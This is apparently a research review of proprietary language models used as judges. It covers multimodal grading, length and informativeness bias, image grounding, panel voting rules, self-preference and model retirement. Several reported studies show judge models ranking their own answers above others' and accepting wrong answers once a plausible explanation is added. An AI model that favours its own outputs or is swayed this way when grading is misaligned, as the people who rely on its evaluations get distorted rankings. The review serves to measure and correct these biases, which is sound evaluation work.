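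*MLLM-Bench* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-4V. The model compared answers from 21 models with those of a fixed baseline on 420 questions about images. Reversing the order of the two answers left 80.3% of its votes unchanged, and the rest leaned slightly towards the second answer. The difference in length between the answers had a negligible effect.

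As with text judges, the results differ partly because Chen and colleagues padded answers, while Ge and colleagues looked at natural differences in length. A longer description of a picture can contain more mistakes, and the penalty for those mistakes could cancel a preference for length.

MLLM-Bench also gave its judge one to three criteria for each question, which only the judge could see. In one example, the models had to estimate the height of a woman standing between two very tall basketball players, and the criteria gave the acceptable range as 165 to 175 cm. Having a range to check should make the judge less likely to favor an answer for its long explanation. The criteria raised GPT-4V's agreement with the majority of four human evaluators from 82.8% to 88.0%. Neither study measured length bias with and without such criteria, so we can only guess how much they contributed to the difference.

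In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) list a later GPT-4V score on the 2024 benchmark of 71.7% on pairs without ties, down from 77.3%. They warn that companies can change the model behind a programming interface without notice. In the same comparison, the much newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 66.8%. Errors in the benchmark's human labels, which a 2026 study had to correct by hand, may be part of the problem.

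### Judge Anything: fifteen tasks across four media

*Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to video and audio, using 100 prompts for each of 15 tasks. In the five understanding tasks, the model gives a written answer about a text, an image, a video, a sound, or a video with sound. In the ten generation tasks, it produces an image, video or sound, for example by editing a video or writing a soundtrack for one.

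Four models responded to each prompt, which gave 6,000 answers to score and 3,000 pairs to compare. Ten annotators supplied the human labels. Five proprietary judges then did the same work under three kinds of instruction:

- **Overall:** analyse the answers and give a verdict.
- **Rubric:** assess six general qualities, such as relevance, clarity and creativity, before the verdict.
- **Checklist:** work through specific points written for that prompt before the verdict.

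Each judge saw the pairs in both orders and could call a tie. The table shows how often its verdict matched the human one.

| Judge | Understanding: overall | Rubric | Checklist | Generation: overall | Rubric | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 63.4% | 60.8% | 52.6% | 32.3% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1% | 47.8% | 53.9% | 52.2% | 41.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 57.5% | 54.7% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 40.5% | 48.5% |
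| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 69.4% | 70.6% | 54.7% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 58.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 52.1% | 52.7% | 52.5% |

The paper's abstract gives averages of 66.55% for understanding and 53.37% for generation, but these come from a majority vote among the five judges using checklists. The average individual judge scored 61.2% on understanding and 47.1% on generation.

With the overall instruction, GPT-4o did 9 points worse on generation than on understanding, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did 6 points worse. Pu and colleagues suggest that judges are better at assessing tasks they can perform themselves. Poor perception can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the human verdict on 77% of video-editing pairs but only 43.5% of text-only pairs. Some tasks probably had more pairs in which one response was clearly better, which made them easier to judge.

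GPT-4o's agreement with people on video editing dropped from 78% with the overall instruction to 3% with either of the more detailed instructions, the rubric and the checklist. A judge that guessed among three options would be right about a third of the time, so 3% means that GPT-4o consistently gave an answer that people rarely gave, probably a tie. Pu and colleagues report that judges often chose ties when the criteria did not suit the task, as with "coherence" in a soundtrack, whereas people picked the answer they liked better overall. They also found that GPT-4o invented details that were in neither answer. GPT-4o's results combine two models, because it could not take sound and pictures together and an audio version replaced it on tasks that needed both.

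Checklists were more useful for scoring. On understanding tasks, they raised every judge's correlation with human scores, from 0.461 to 0.623 for GPT-4o and from 0.423 to 0.554 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved most, from 0.456 to 0.745. It had drafted the checklists, which people then edited, so it may have had an advantage in applying them. On generation tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash's correlation rose from 0.415 to 0.476, but GPT-4o's fell from 0.444 to 0.343.

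### What happens when the image disappears

If a judge relies on the picture, its accuracy should drop when the picture is missing. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, using the 2024 benchmark, after correcting its labels, and the harder VL-RewardBench.

| Judge | 2024 benchmark: with image | Without image | VL-RewardBench: with image | Without image |
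|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |

The judges could perform this well without the picture because the better answer is usually also the more informative one, with more explanation, context or examples. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. On the 2024 benchmark, people preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs, usually because the other one was wrong. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs when they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one. Its overall accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3, or about 66%. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, it would be about 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

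In one case, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the name was not visible, and the other invented a name and claimed it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although it answered correctly when asked the question directly.

Zou and colleagues call the gap between the two accuracies informativeness bias. It was 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison may be unfair to GPT-4o, because its own labels define which answer is informative, and the same features could influence both its labels and its judgments. Length explains only part of the bias. When the two answers were nearly equal in length, the gap was still 44.6 points for GPT-4o and 33.7 for Gemini.

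The proposed remedy has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into one reference text, and compare the original answers with that text. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 66.9% to 73.4%, but it takes about twice as long. GPT-4o still chose wrongly on more than half of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. Having the judge write its own answer first, without using the candidates, was less successful, since GPT-4o then rejected correct details merely because its own answer had left them out.

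A small drop in accuracy does not prove that a judge ignores the image. If, out of 100 verdicts, removing the image made 10 correct ones wrong and 9 wrong ones correct, accuracy would fall by one point even though 19 verdicts had changed. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) instead counts changed verdicts, on a different task in which judges assess reasoning about an image. Its four proprietary judges, including GPT-4o, changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was an unrelated picture. A blank image is therefore a poor test of whether a judge reads the content, since the judge may just be reacting to having no picture.

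An image can also sway a judge when it should have no influence. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), judges evaluated text alongside an image, under guidelines to ignore the image. The image gave them no useful information and made their verdicts less stable.

### Editing the image so that a false claim becomes true

Khanbayov and Kurban's main test changes what the picture shows. Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 30 and a piece of reasoning says 40. The judge should reject the reasoning. If the researchers redraw the bar at 40 and leave the text alone, the judge should now accept it. Their score is

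grounding score = (share of verdicts that change after the edit) − (share that change after harmless re-encoding of the image).

A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1. But a judge can also score 0 if it looks at the image but misses the edit. To separate the two cases, the researchers showed each judge the original image and measured how often it rated the correct reasoning above the version with the false claim. A judge that cannot see the image should do this at most half the time.

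| Judge | Grounding score | Rated the correct reasoning higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 87% |

Under the researchers' assumptions, the gap between the two columns, minus the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding, is how much less accurately a judge reads the edited image than the original. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the gap is 17 percentage points and re-encoding accounts for 3, so it read the edited image 14 points less accurately. Claude's 50% does not prove that it could not see the images, because a judge that gives both versions the same score also fails the test.

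The grounding score can be misleading by itself. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, for example, detected the false claim on each of 22 science questions, yet its grounding score was 0. Across the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

### How current judges compare

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 judges on questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. Each judge saw the image and an answer, sometimes with a short explanation supporting it, and decided whether to accept the answer. The table gives the results for the six proprietary judges.

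| Judge | Wrong answers rejected: no explanation | With explanation | Right answers rejected: no explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.1% | 35.4% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6% | 33.0% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 22.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 13.5% | 7.1% | 4.8% |

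Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly the best at catching wrong answers, but it still accepted more than a third of them. With 96 wrong answers, the margin of error on each figure is up to 10 points, so the order of the judges in the middle is uncertain. The GPT judges may also have been at a disadvantage, because the wrong answers came from GPT-5.4 mini and a related judge could easily misread an image in the same way. GPT-5.4 mini itself caught fewer than one in five of them.

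Averaged over all 14 judges, an explanation lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 points, but it also lowered the rejection of right answers by 10.7. To see whether the judges had become less discerning or merely more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

- d′ = z(W) − z(R), the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones
- c = ½[z(W) + z(R)], the reluctance to accept an answer

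W and R are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, an explanation reduced W from 40.6% to 17.7% and R from 20.7% to 4.8%. Its d′ rose slightly, from about 0.6 to 0.7, while c fell from −0.5 to −1.3. The judge distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as before, but accepted more of both. On average across the 14 judges, c also fell and d′ did not clearly change.

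Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques reduced judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points, about as much as a plain justification did, and the techniques with the strongest rhetoric worked no better than the others. Generic text unrelated to the answer made judges slightly stricter. Judges seem to be swayed by a specific reason to believe the answer, even when the picture contradicts it.

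Removing the image confirmed that these judges were using it. With blank images, d′ fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and type of explanation. But visual evidence can also mislead a judge. In a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, the figure fell to 50.3%.

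On average, judges rejected more wrong answers when told to decide conservatively or to answer the question themselves first, but the results varied too much to recommend either instruction without testing it. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B and lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

Judges still score lower than people on broader benchmarks. In Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), *Multimodal RewardBench*, the best judges of early 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right answer 72% of the time. For the benchmark's 2026 successor, which has different tasks, Khanbayov and Kurban cite 75% to 80% for the strongest model and more than 90% for humans. The 2026 experiments that removed or edited pictures used still images, so they cannot show whether newer judges still have the problems with video and sound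 that *Judge Anything* found in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

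## How is a panel of proprietary judges built?

To build a panel, researchers give the same answers to several judges and combine the verdicts under a rule chosen in advance. Panels work most directly against self-preference, because a judge that favours its own company's answers has only one vote among several. This protection is partial and depends on who made the judges, how the votes are combined and how often the other judges split.

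### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to compare six chatbots on 100 prompts, using three judges.

1. **Choose the judges.** They should come from different companies, ideally ones whose models are not in the comparison. The five-judge vote in *Judge Anything* included four Google models, which had a majority without GPT-4o.
2. **Fix one instruction.** Every judge gets the same wording, criteria and options, including whether it may call a tie. The developer also records each judge's exact version and settings.
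3. **Hide the model names.** This includes any place where an answer names its own maker.
4. **Judge both orders.** The 15 pairings of six chatbots make 1,500 comparisons over 100 prompts. Three judges and two orders turn these into 9,000 judgments.
5. **Record ties and failures separately.** A judge may refuse to answer or reply in a form that the program cannot read. A missing verdict is not a tie, and it leaves a three-judge panel with two votes, which can split evenly.
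6. **Combine the verdicts,** using a rule chosen before anyone sees the results.
7. **Compare the rankings.** The developer ranks the chatbots by each judge's verdicts alone as well as by the panel's. A combined score can hide a judge that ranks its own company's chatbot far higher than the others do.

### Combining the verdicts

The voting rule can decide the winner. Suppose three judges score two answers from 1 to 5.

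| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Answer Y | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.7 |

Answer X wins a majority vote because two of the three judges score it higher. Answer Y wins on average score because Judge 3 scores it four points higher, while the other two judges each score X only one point higher. If the developer requires unanimity, neither answer wins.

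Majority voting suits yes-or-no questions, but it ignores how strongly each judge prefers an answer. Averaging the scores uses that information but gives more influence to judges whose scores vary more. Requiring unanimity produces fewer labels. It is useful for choosing training data or finding comparisons that a person should check, but it discards the hard cases, so accuracy measured on the rest will be too high. None of these rules removes a preference that all the judges share.

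The panel's verdict can depend on how ties are counted. Suppose one of three judges picks X in both orders, while the other two change their verdicts when the order changes. Counting by judge gives one vote for X and two ties, so X has no majority. Counting all six judgments gives X a win by four to two. Either rule is defensible, but choosing one after seeing the results lets a developer decide whether X wins.

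### Why two judges cannot settle a disagreement

With two judges, a majority vote requires unanimity. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash compare models X and Y on 100 pairs. Both prefer X on 50 pairs, both prefer Y on 30, and they split on 20. Counting each split as half a win for each model gives X a win rate of 60%, while dropping the splits gives 62.5%. If one of the two judges were right about every split, the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

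A person can still use the 20 splits to decide which comparisons to examine. If X is a GPT model and Y is a Gemini model, and each judge usually votes for its own company's model when they split, self-preference is an obvious possible explanation. But a person can't tell from the votes alone which judge is biased, or whether both are.

A third judge breaks every split between the other two, so its vote alone decides those 20 pairs, and its biases matter most there.

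### The paper that popularised panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several small ones. The researchers, who worked at Cohere, built their panel, PoLL, from Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared it with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The panel was not entirely proprietary, because Cohere had published Command R's weights.

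The paper uses six datasets, counting HotpotQA twice because it appears in two settings. Five of the six test question answering, where a judge only has to decide whether an answer contains the reference answer. The panel decided these by majority vote. The sixth consists of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. For these, the judges compared each model's answer with one from GPT-4 on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the scores because three judges often produced no clear majority.

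The first three columns below give Cohen's kappa with human annotators. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking of models and the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
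| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column, but so did Haiku and GPT-3.5 individually. Most of the panel's lead on question answering therefore came from GPT-4 doing badly, not from combining votes. Compared with its best member, the panel gained 0.014 on Natural Questions, 0.004 on TriviaQA and 0.048 on the Arena ranking, and lost 0.006 on HotpotQA. The better argument for the panel is that the best single judge changed from column to column, so a developer without human labels would not know which one to pick.

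GPT-4's weakness as a judge was partly due to the wording of its prompt. On Natural Questions, its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, which closed most of the gap with the panel. The same instruction made Haiku very slightly better, Command R slightly worse and GPT-3.5 much worse. Giving every judge the same prompt makes a panel easy to describe, but it can make some of the judges perform worse.

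The panel also cost less than GPT-4 Turbo, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, against $10 and $30. For 10,000 judgments with 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output each, that comes to about $34 instead of $260. The saving came from using small models. A panel of three flagship models would cost roughly three times as much as a single flagship model.

The researchers checked for self-preference by comparing the accuracy each judge gave each model with the accuracy human annotators gave it. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that need several searches to answer, each model that was also a judge got its highest score from itself. On the Arena prompts, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters ranked that version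 fourth.

### Why self-preference suits a panel

Self-preference leads each judge to favour a different model, so combining their judgments reduces the effect of each bias. If one of three judges overrates its own answers by 0.9 points and the other two are neutral about them, the average is 0.3 points too high. In a majority vote, the biased judge changes the result only when the other two split. A panel of three models from one company would lose much of this advantage.

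*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found the pattern in GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its benchmark has long conversations about images, where the user adds instructions along the way, such as starting every sentence with a certain letter. The two judges and a group of people scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| Answers from | Accuracy: Gemini judge | GPT-4o judge | People | Following instructions: Gemini judge | GPT-4o judge | People |
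|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.95 | 7.36 | 6.04 | 7.61 | 8.33 | 3.80 |
| GPT-4o | 7.07 | 7.82 | 6.70 | 7.65 | 9.06 | 4.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.92 | 7.44 | 6.33 | 7.81 | 9.01 | 5.32 |

Epstein and colleagues conclude that each judge favoured its own model, but this is true only relative to the other judge. Gemini rated GPT-4o's answers as more accurate than its own by 0.12 points, while GPT-4o put the gap at 0.46. Human raters put it at 0.66, so by their standard Gemini understated GPT-4o's lead on accuracy and GPT-4o did not exaggerate it.

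The scores for following instructions are stronger evidence against GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o rated itself just above Claude, while people rated Claude 0.91 points higher. A program that checked compliance directly found that Claude followed 77% of the instructions and GPT-4o 65%, consistent with the human ratings.

Averaging the two judges' scores gives the same order as the human scores on both criteria, so even a two-judge panel would have helped here. But Claude's average for following instructions is only 0.06 points above GPT-4o's. Both judges also scored far too high, with an average of 8.2 for following instructions, compared with 4.5 from people. Combining their scores could not have revealed this without the human ratings.

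### Self-preference in current judges

The bias has not gone away. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions submitted by practising US physicians. The same eight models then ranked all the answers to each question, without seeing who wrote them. For every answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

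Because the answer stays the same, good writing alone does not make a model appear to prefer its own answers. In the table, rank 1 is the best, and the average ranks follow from the study's published win rates and overall rankings.

| Judge | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
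| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5's self-preference looks moderate because the other judges already placed its answers second on average, which left room for a gap of about one place at most. It came close to that limit by ranking its own answers first almost every time.

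Hiding the models' names did not prevent the bias. On 200 of the questions, average self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the scoring criteria made no clear difference either. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers themselves, such as style or the kind of evidence cited. A model may also apply the same standard of good medical advice when writing and when judging, which would produce this result even if it did not recognize its own work. Ansari and colleagues had not finished collecting physicians' verdicts, so the study cannot show whether Sol or the other judges ranked Sol's answers more accurately.

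Even with eight judges, models' verdicts on their own answers affected the overall ranking. With every verdict included, Sol came fourth, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. Leaving out each model's verdict on its own answers puts Sonnet ahead, with an average rank of 4.5 to Sol's 4.7. A developer can apply this recusal rule to any panel with enough judges, but it does not remove preferences within a model family, because Terra, another OpenAI model, would still be judging Sol.

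### Three recent panels, and what their checks could detect

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts broke each reference answer into short statements, and three judges decided by majority vote whether the chatbot's answer made each one. The researchers then removed one judge at a time to see how often the remaining two disagreed.

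| Judge removed | How often the other two split | Kappa between the other two | How often the other two outvoted this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 0.724 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 0.773 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22.0% | 0.579 | 2% |

The last column follows from the splits. When the three judges split, exactly one disagrees with the other two. GPT-5.4 therefore disagreed with both other judges on (14.0 + 11.1 − 22.0)/2, or about 1.6%, of the statements.

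Shaik and colleagues argue that all three judges are needed because no pair reproduces the full panel's verdicts. But GPT-5.4 alone reproduces about 98% of them. It was the middle judge in strictness, accepting 53.6% of the statements, compared with 63.5% for Claude and 41.7% for Gemini. When judges differ mainly in strictness, a majority vote follows the middle one. The voting rule also strongly affects the pass rate, which would be at most 41.7% if all three judges had to accept a statement and at least 63.5% if one acceptance were enough.

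The test shows how much the verdicts depend on having each judge on the panel, but not whether they are right, because it includes no human verdicts on the same statements. It also cannot detect self-preference, because it pools the answers of all the chatbots. This gap is significant, since the three chatbots came from the same companies as the judges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking finished 2.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and the panel's verdict nearly always matched the OpenAI judge's. Publishing each judge's pass rate for each chatbot would show whether self-preference affected the results.

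*FullFront* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a panel to audit a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored how closely web pages built by models matched the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4, the open model Qwen3-VL and human experts also scored a sample of 200. All four model judges ranked the six models being tested in the same order as the human experts.

This check could detect self-preference because it compared the judges' scores with human scores, and it found none in Gemini. Gemini scored its own pages 0.38 points higher than people did, but it also scored GPT-5's pages 0.37 points higher and Claude's 0.39 points higher. Claude scored all three models' pages lower than people did, by nearly equal amounts. The check did not cover GPT models as judges because the panel did not include one, and it could not test Grok for self-preference because no Grok model had built any of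 the pages.

The identical rankings also hid how poor a judge Grok was. Its scores for individual pages correlated at only 0.361 with the human scores, compared with 0.769 for Gemini, and at 0.410 with its own scores when the researchers repeated the test. Averaging over many pages removed enough of this noise to produce the right order, but Grok's averages for the top three models were only 0.05 points apart. If each of its scores varies by about 1.1 points between runs, as the reported variation suggests, an average over 200 pages varies by about 0.08, so another run could easily have changed the order.

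A simple average would also have given these judges unequal influence. Gemini's average scores for the six models spanned 3.5 points and Grok's spanned 1.0, so Gemini would have affected the gaps between models over three times as much.

A panel can rescore a sample of the answers that a single model has judged. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether seven chatbots keep following an instruction through a long conversation. GPT-5.4 judged all the answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rescored 200 of them. Claude agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94.0% of the sample (kappa 0.87), and Gemini agreed on 91.5% (kappa 0.82). All three judges ranked the chatbots in the same order.

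That is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on the choice of judge. It is weaker evidence about preference judging, because checking a rule such as "answer in exactly three bullet points" involves little taste. The disagreements were concentrated in conversations that required the chatbot to keep up a certain persona or style, where taste matters more.

The check for self-preference was much weaker. All three judges were also among the chatbots being tested, although Zhu and Yuan state elsewhere that the main judge never evaluated itself. The largest self-preference they found, 1.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4, was not statistically significant. But 200 answers from seven chatbots is about 29 each, so a single changed verdict moves a chatbot's score by more than three points. A sample this small could easily miss a bias large enough to change a close ranking.

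### When a judge changes or disappears

A proprietary judge runs on its owner's servers, so nobody else can keep a copy. Developers can no longer call Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a developer pointed out that Google had changed the shutdown date in its documentation from 31 March to 1 June 2026. The AI Tools History Archive lists the model as discontinued from 1 June.

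Whether GPT-4o is still available depends on the version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 17 February 2026 as the removal date for "chatgpt-4o-latest", and its emailed *Deprecation notice* gave 23 July for several audio and search versions. At least one early version was still available in October 2026, when Lukassen and colleagues used it to rerun the CALM tests. A developer therefore needs to check the exact version name on OpenAI's list, where "deprecated" means that a model still works but has a shutdown date, and "shutdown" means that it no longer accepts requests.

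Newer judges do not last much longer. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, according to the website Private DevOps. The guide *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026) also lists GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for retirement. Without those two models, nobody can exactly repeat the comparison in Verga and colleagues' paper.

A retired judge returns an error message. A silent update is harder to notice because the same model name starts returning verdicts from a different model. Microsoft's Azure cloud service was due to start upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March 2026, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. A developer tracking a chatbot's win rate at the time could have mistaken a change in the judge for a change in the chatbot.

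A developer can detect silent updates to a judge by having it periodically compare a fixed set of old answers again. If a model's win rate on those unchanged answers moves from 60% to 66%, the six-point change comes from the judge. Using a dated version name, where the provider offers one, prevents most silent updates. Zhu and Yuan recorded such names for every model and published the raw outputs.

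A model's retirement is more likely to affect a panel than a single judge, because losing any member changes the panel. The notice period gives researchers time to run the old judge and its replacement on the same answers and measure the difference. After that, other researchers have only the old judge's saved verdicts. They can use these to try a different voting rule, calculate flip rates or leave out each model's verdicts on its own answers. But they cannot test a new instruction, add a chatbot to the ranking or have the judge compare the answers in reversed order if the original researchers didn't.

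Including an open model helps because anyone can keep its weights. In Sun and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.764, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and were just as consistent from run to run.

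## Which biases does a panel cancel, and which does it keep?

Averaging several judges cancels a bias only to the extent that they have it in opposite directions. When all the judges are biased in the same direction, the panel is too, and a majority vote can be more biased than any single judge. Self-preference is easier to cancel, because each judge favours a different model. Judges from rival companies often share the same biases on length, formatting, position and tone.

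### A score in four parts

A judge's score for an answer is the sum of four parts:

score = q + b + d + e

- q is the quality of the answer, by whatever standard the developer has chosen.
- b is the shared bias, which is the same for every judge on the panel.
- d is the judge-specific bias, the amount by which this judge's bias differs from the shared one.
- e is noise, which changes from run to run.

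Averaging the scores of k judges gives

average score = q + b + (d₁ + … + dₖ)/k + (e₁ + … + eₖ)/k

Averaging k judges shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√k if it is independent from judge to judge, so three judges reduce it by 42%. Judge-specific bias shrinks at the same rate, on average, if the developer draws the judges at random from a large pool in which positive and negative biases balance. A panel of three is a small sample, though, so it may keep some bias. Biases of +0.6, −0.1 and −0.5 average to zero, while +0.6, +0.5 and −0.2 average to +0.3.

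Averaging does not reduce shared bias, however large the panel, because every judge adds the same b. Quality, q, is also the same for every judge, so q and b cannot be told apart from the scores alone. If three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may be worth 8, or it may be worth 7 and have a layout they all like.

With suitable test pairs, a developer can measure each judge's total bias, b + d. If all the judges are biased in the same direction, the size of the panel's bias equals the average size of its members' biases. If some are biased in the opposite direction, the panel's bias is smaller. In both cases, the panel can still be more biased than its least biased member.

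### Padding partly cancels, markdown does not

These totals for three proprietary judges come from Soumik's pairs of answers with the same content. Scores range from −1 to +1, and positive scores mean a preference for the longer answer or for markdown. The last column is calculated from the judges' separate scores, not measured in a panel experiment.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Average |
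|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, plain prompt | +0.40 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| Padding, step-by-step reasoning | +0.40 | +0.06 | +0.26 | +0.24 |
| Padding, reasoning, criteria and swapping | +0.32 | +0.14 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Markdown, all topics | +0.76 | +0.68 | +0.10 | +0.51 |
| Markdown, maths | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.35 | +0.78 |
| Markdown, creative writing | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.07 |

With the plain prompt, the padding biases have mixed signs and mostly cancel. Ignoring the signs, the average judge is 0.19 from neutral, and the panel is 0.08 from neutral. GPT-4o alone is closer, at −0.04, but with 50 pairs per judge these small differences could easily be due to chance.

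The cancellation also disappears when the prompt asks the judges to reason first. All three then favour the longer answer, and their average bias triples to +0.24. A developer who tested the panel and then improved the prompt would lose the benefit without noticing.

All three judges favor markdown, so combining them doesn't cancel the bias. The panel's score of +0.51 is five times GPT-4o's, so a developer who added Gemini and Claude to check GPT-4o's verdicts would make the formatting bias much worse. The panel is also further than GPT-4o from human preference. On the 30 pairs that two people also judged, the three models chose markdown 78% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the people and 53% for GPT-4o alone.

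Judges can share a bias on one topic but not on another. On creative writing, GPT-4o's preference for prose offsets Gemini's preference for markdown, and the panel is almost neutral. On maths, the panel's bias is close to the maximum possible.

Adding more judges would not reduce the padding or markdown bias. Adding Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the other two models in the experiment, raises the average padding score with the plain prompt from +0.08 to +0.18 and the markdown score from +0.51 to +0.53.

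*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) tested whether biases cancel in a panel of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two very small open models. It measured bias as the correlation between an answer's length and its score. The correlation ranged from −0.177 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to +0.234 for SmolLM2, one of the open models, but was +0.010 for the panel's average score, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

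The OpenAI judges marked long answers down and the small open ones marked them up, so the panel needed weak judges to cancel the length bias of the strong ones. But adding judges lowered a reliability coefficient based on how well they agreed. It was 0.70 for the two judges that agreed best, 0.45 with a third and 0.40 with a fourth. A poor judge with the opposite bias can therefore make a panel look neutral on length while making its scores less useful.

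### A majority vote can amplify a shared bias

Averaging leaves a shared bias as it was, but a majority vote can increase it. If there are no ties, Claude's markdown score of +0.68 means that it chooses markdown 84% of the time. Suppose three judges each do so, independently of one another. Markdown wins the vote if all three choose it or if exactly two do:

P(majority for markdown) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

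With p = 0.84, this is 0.593 + 0.339, or 93%. With five such judges, it is 97%. The same arithmetic applies to repeated runs of one judge, where a majority vote strengthens a mild preference for a slot.

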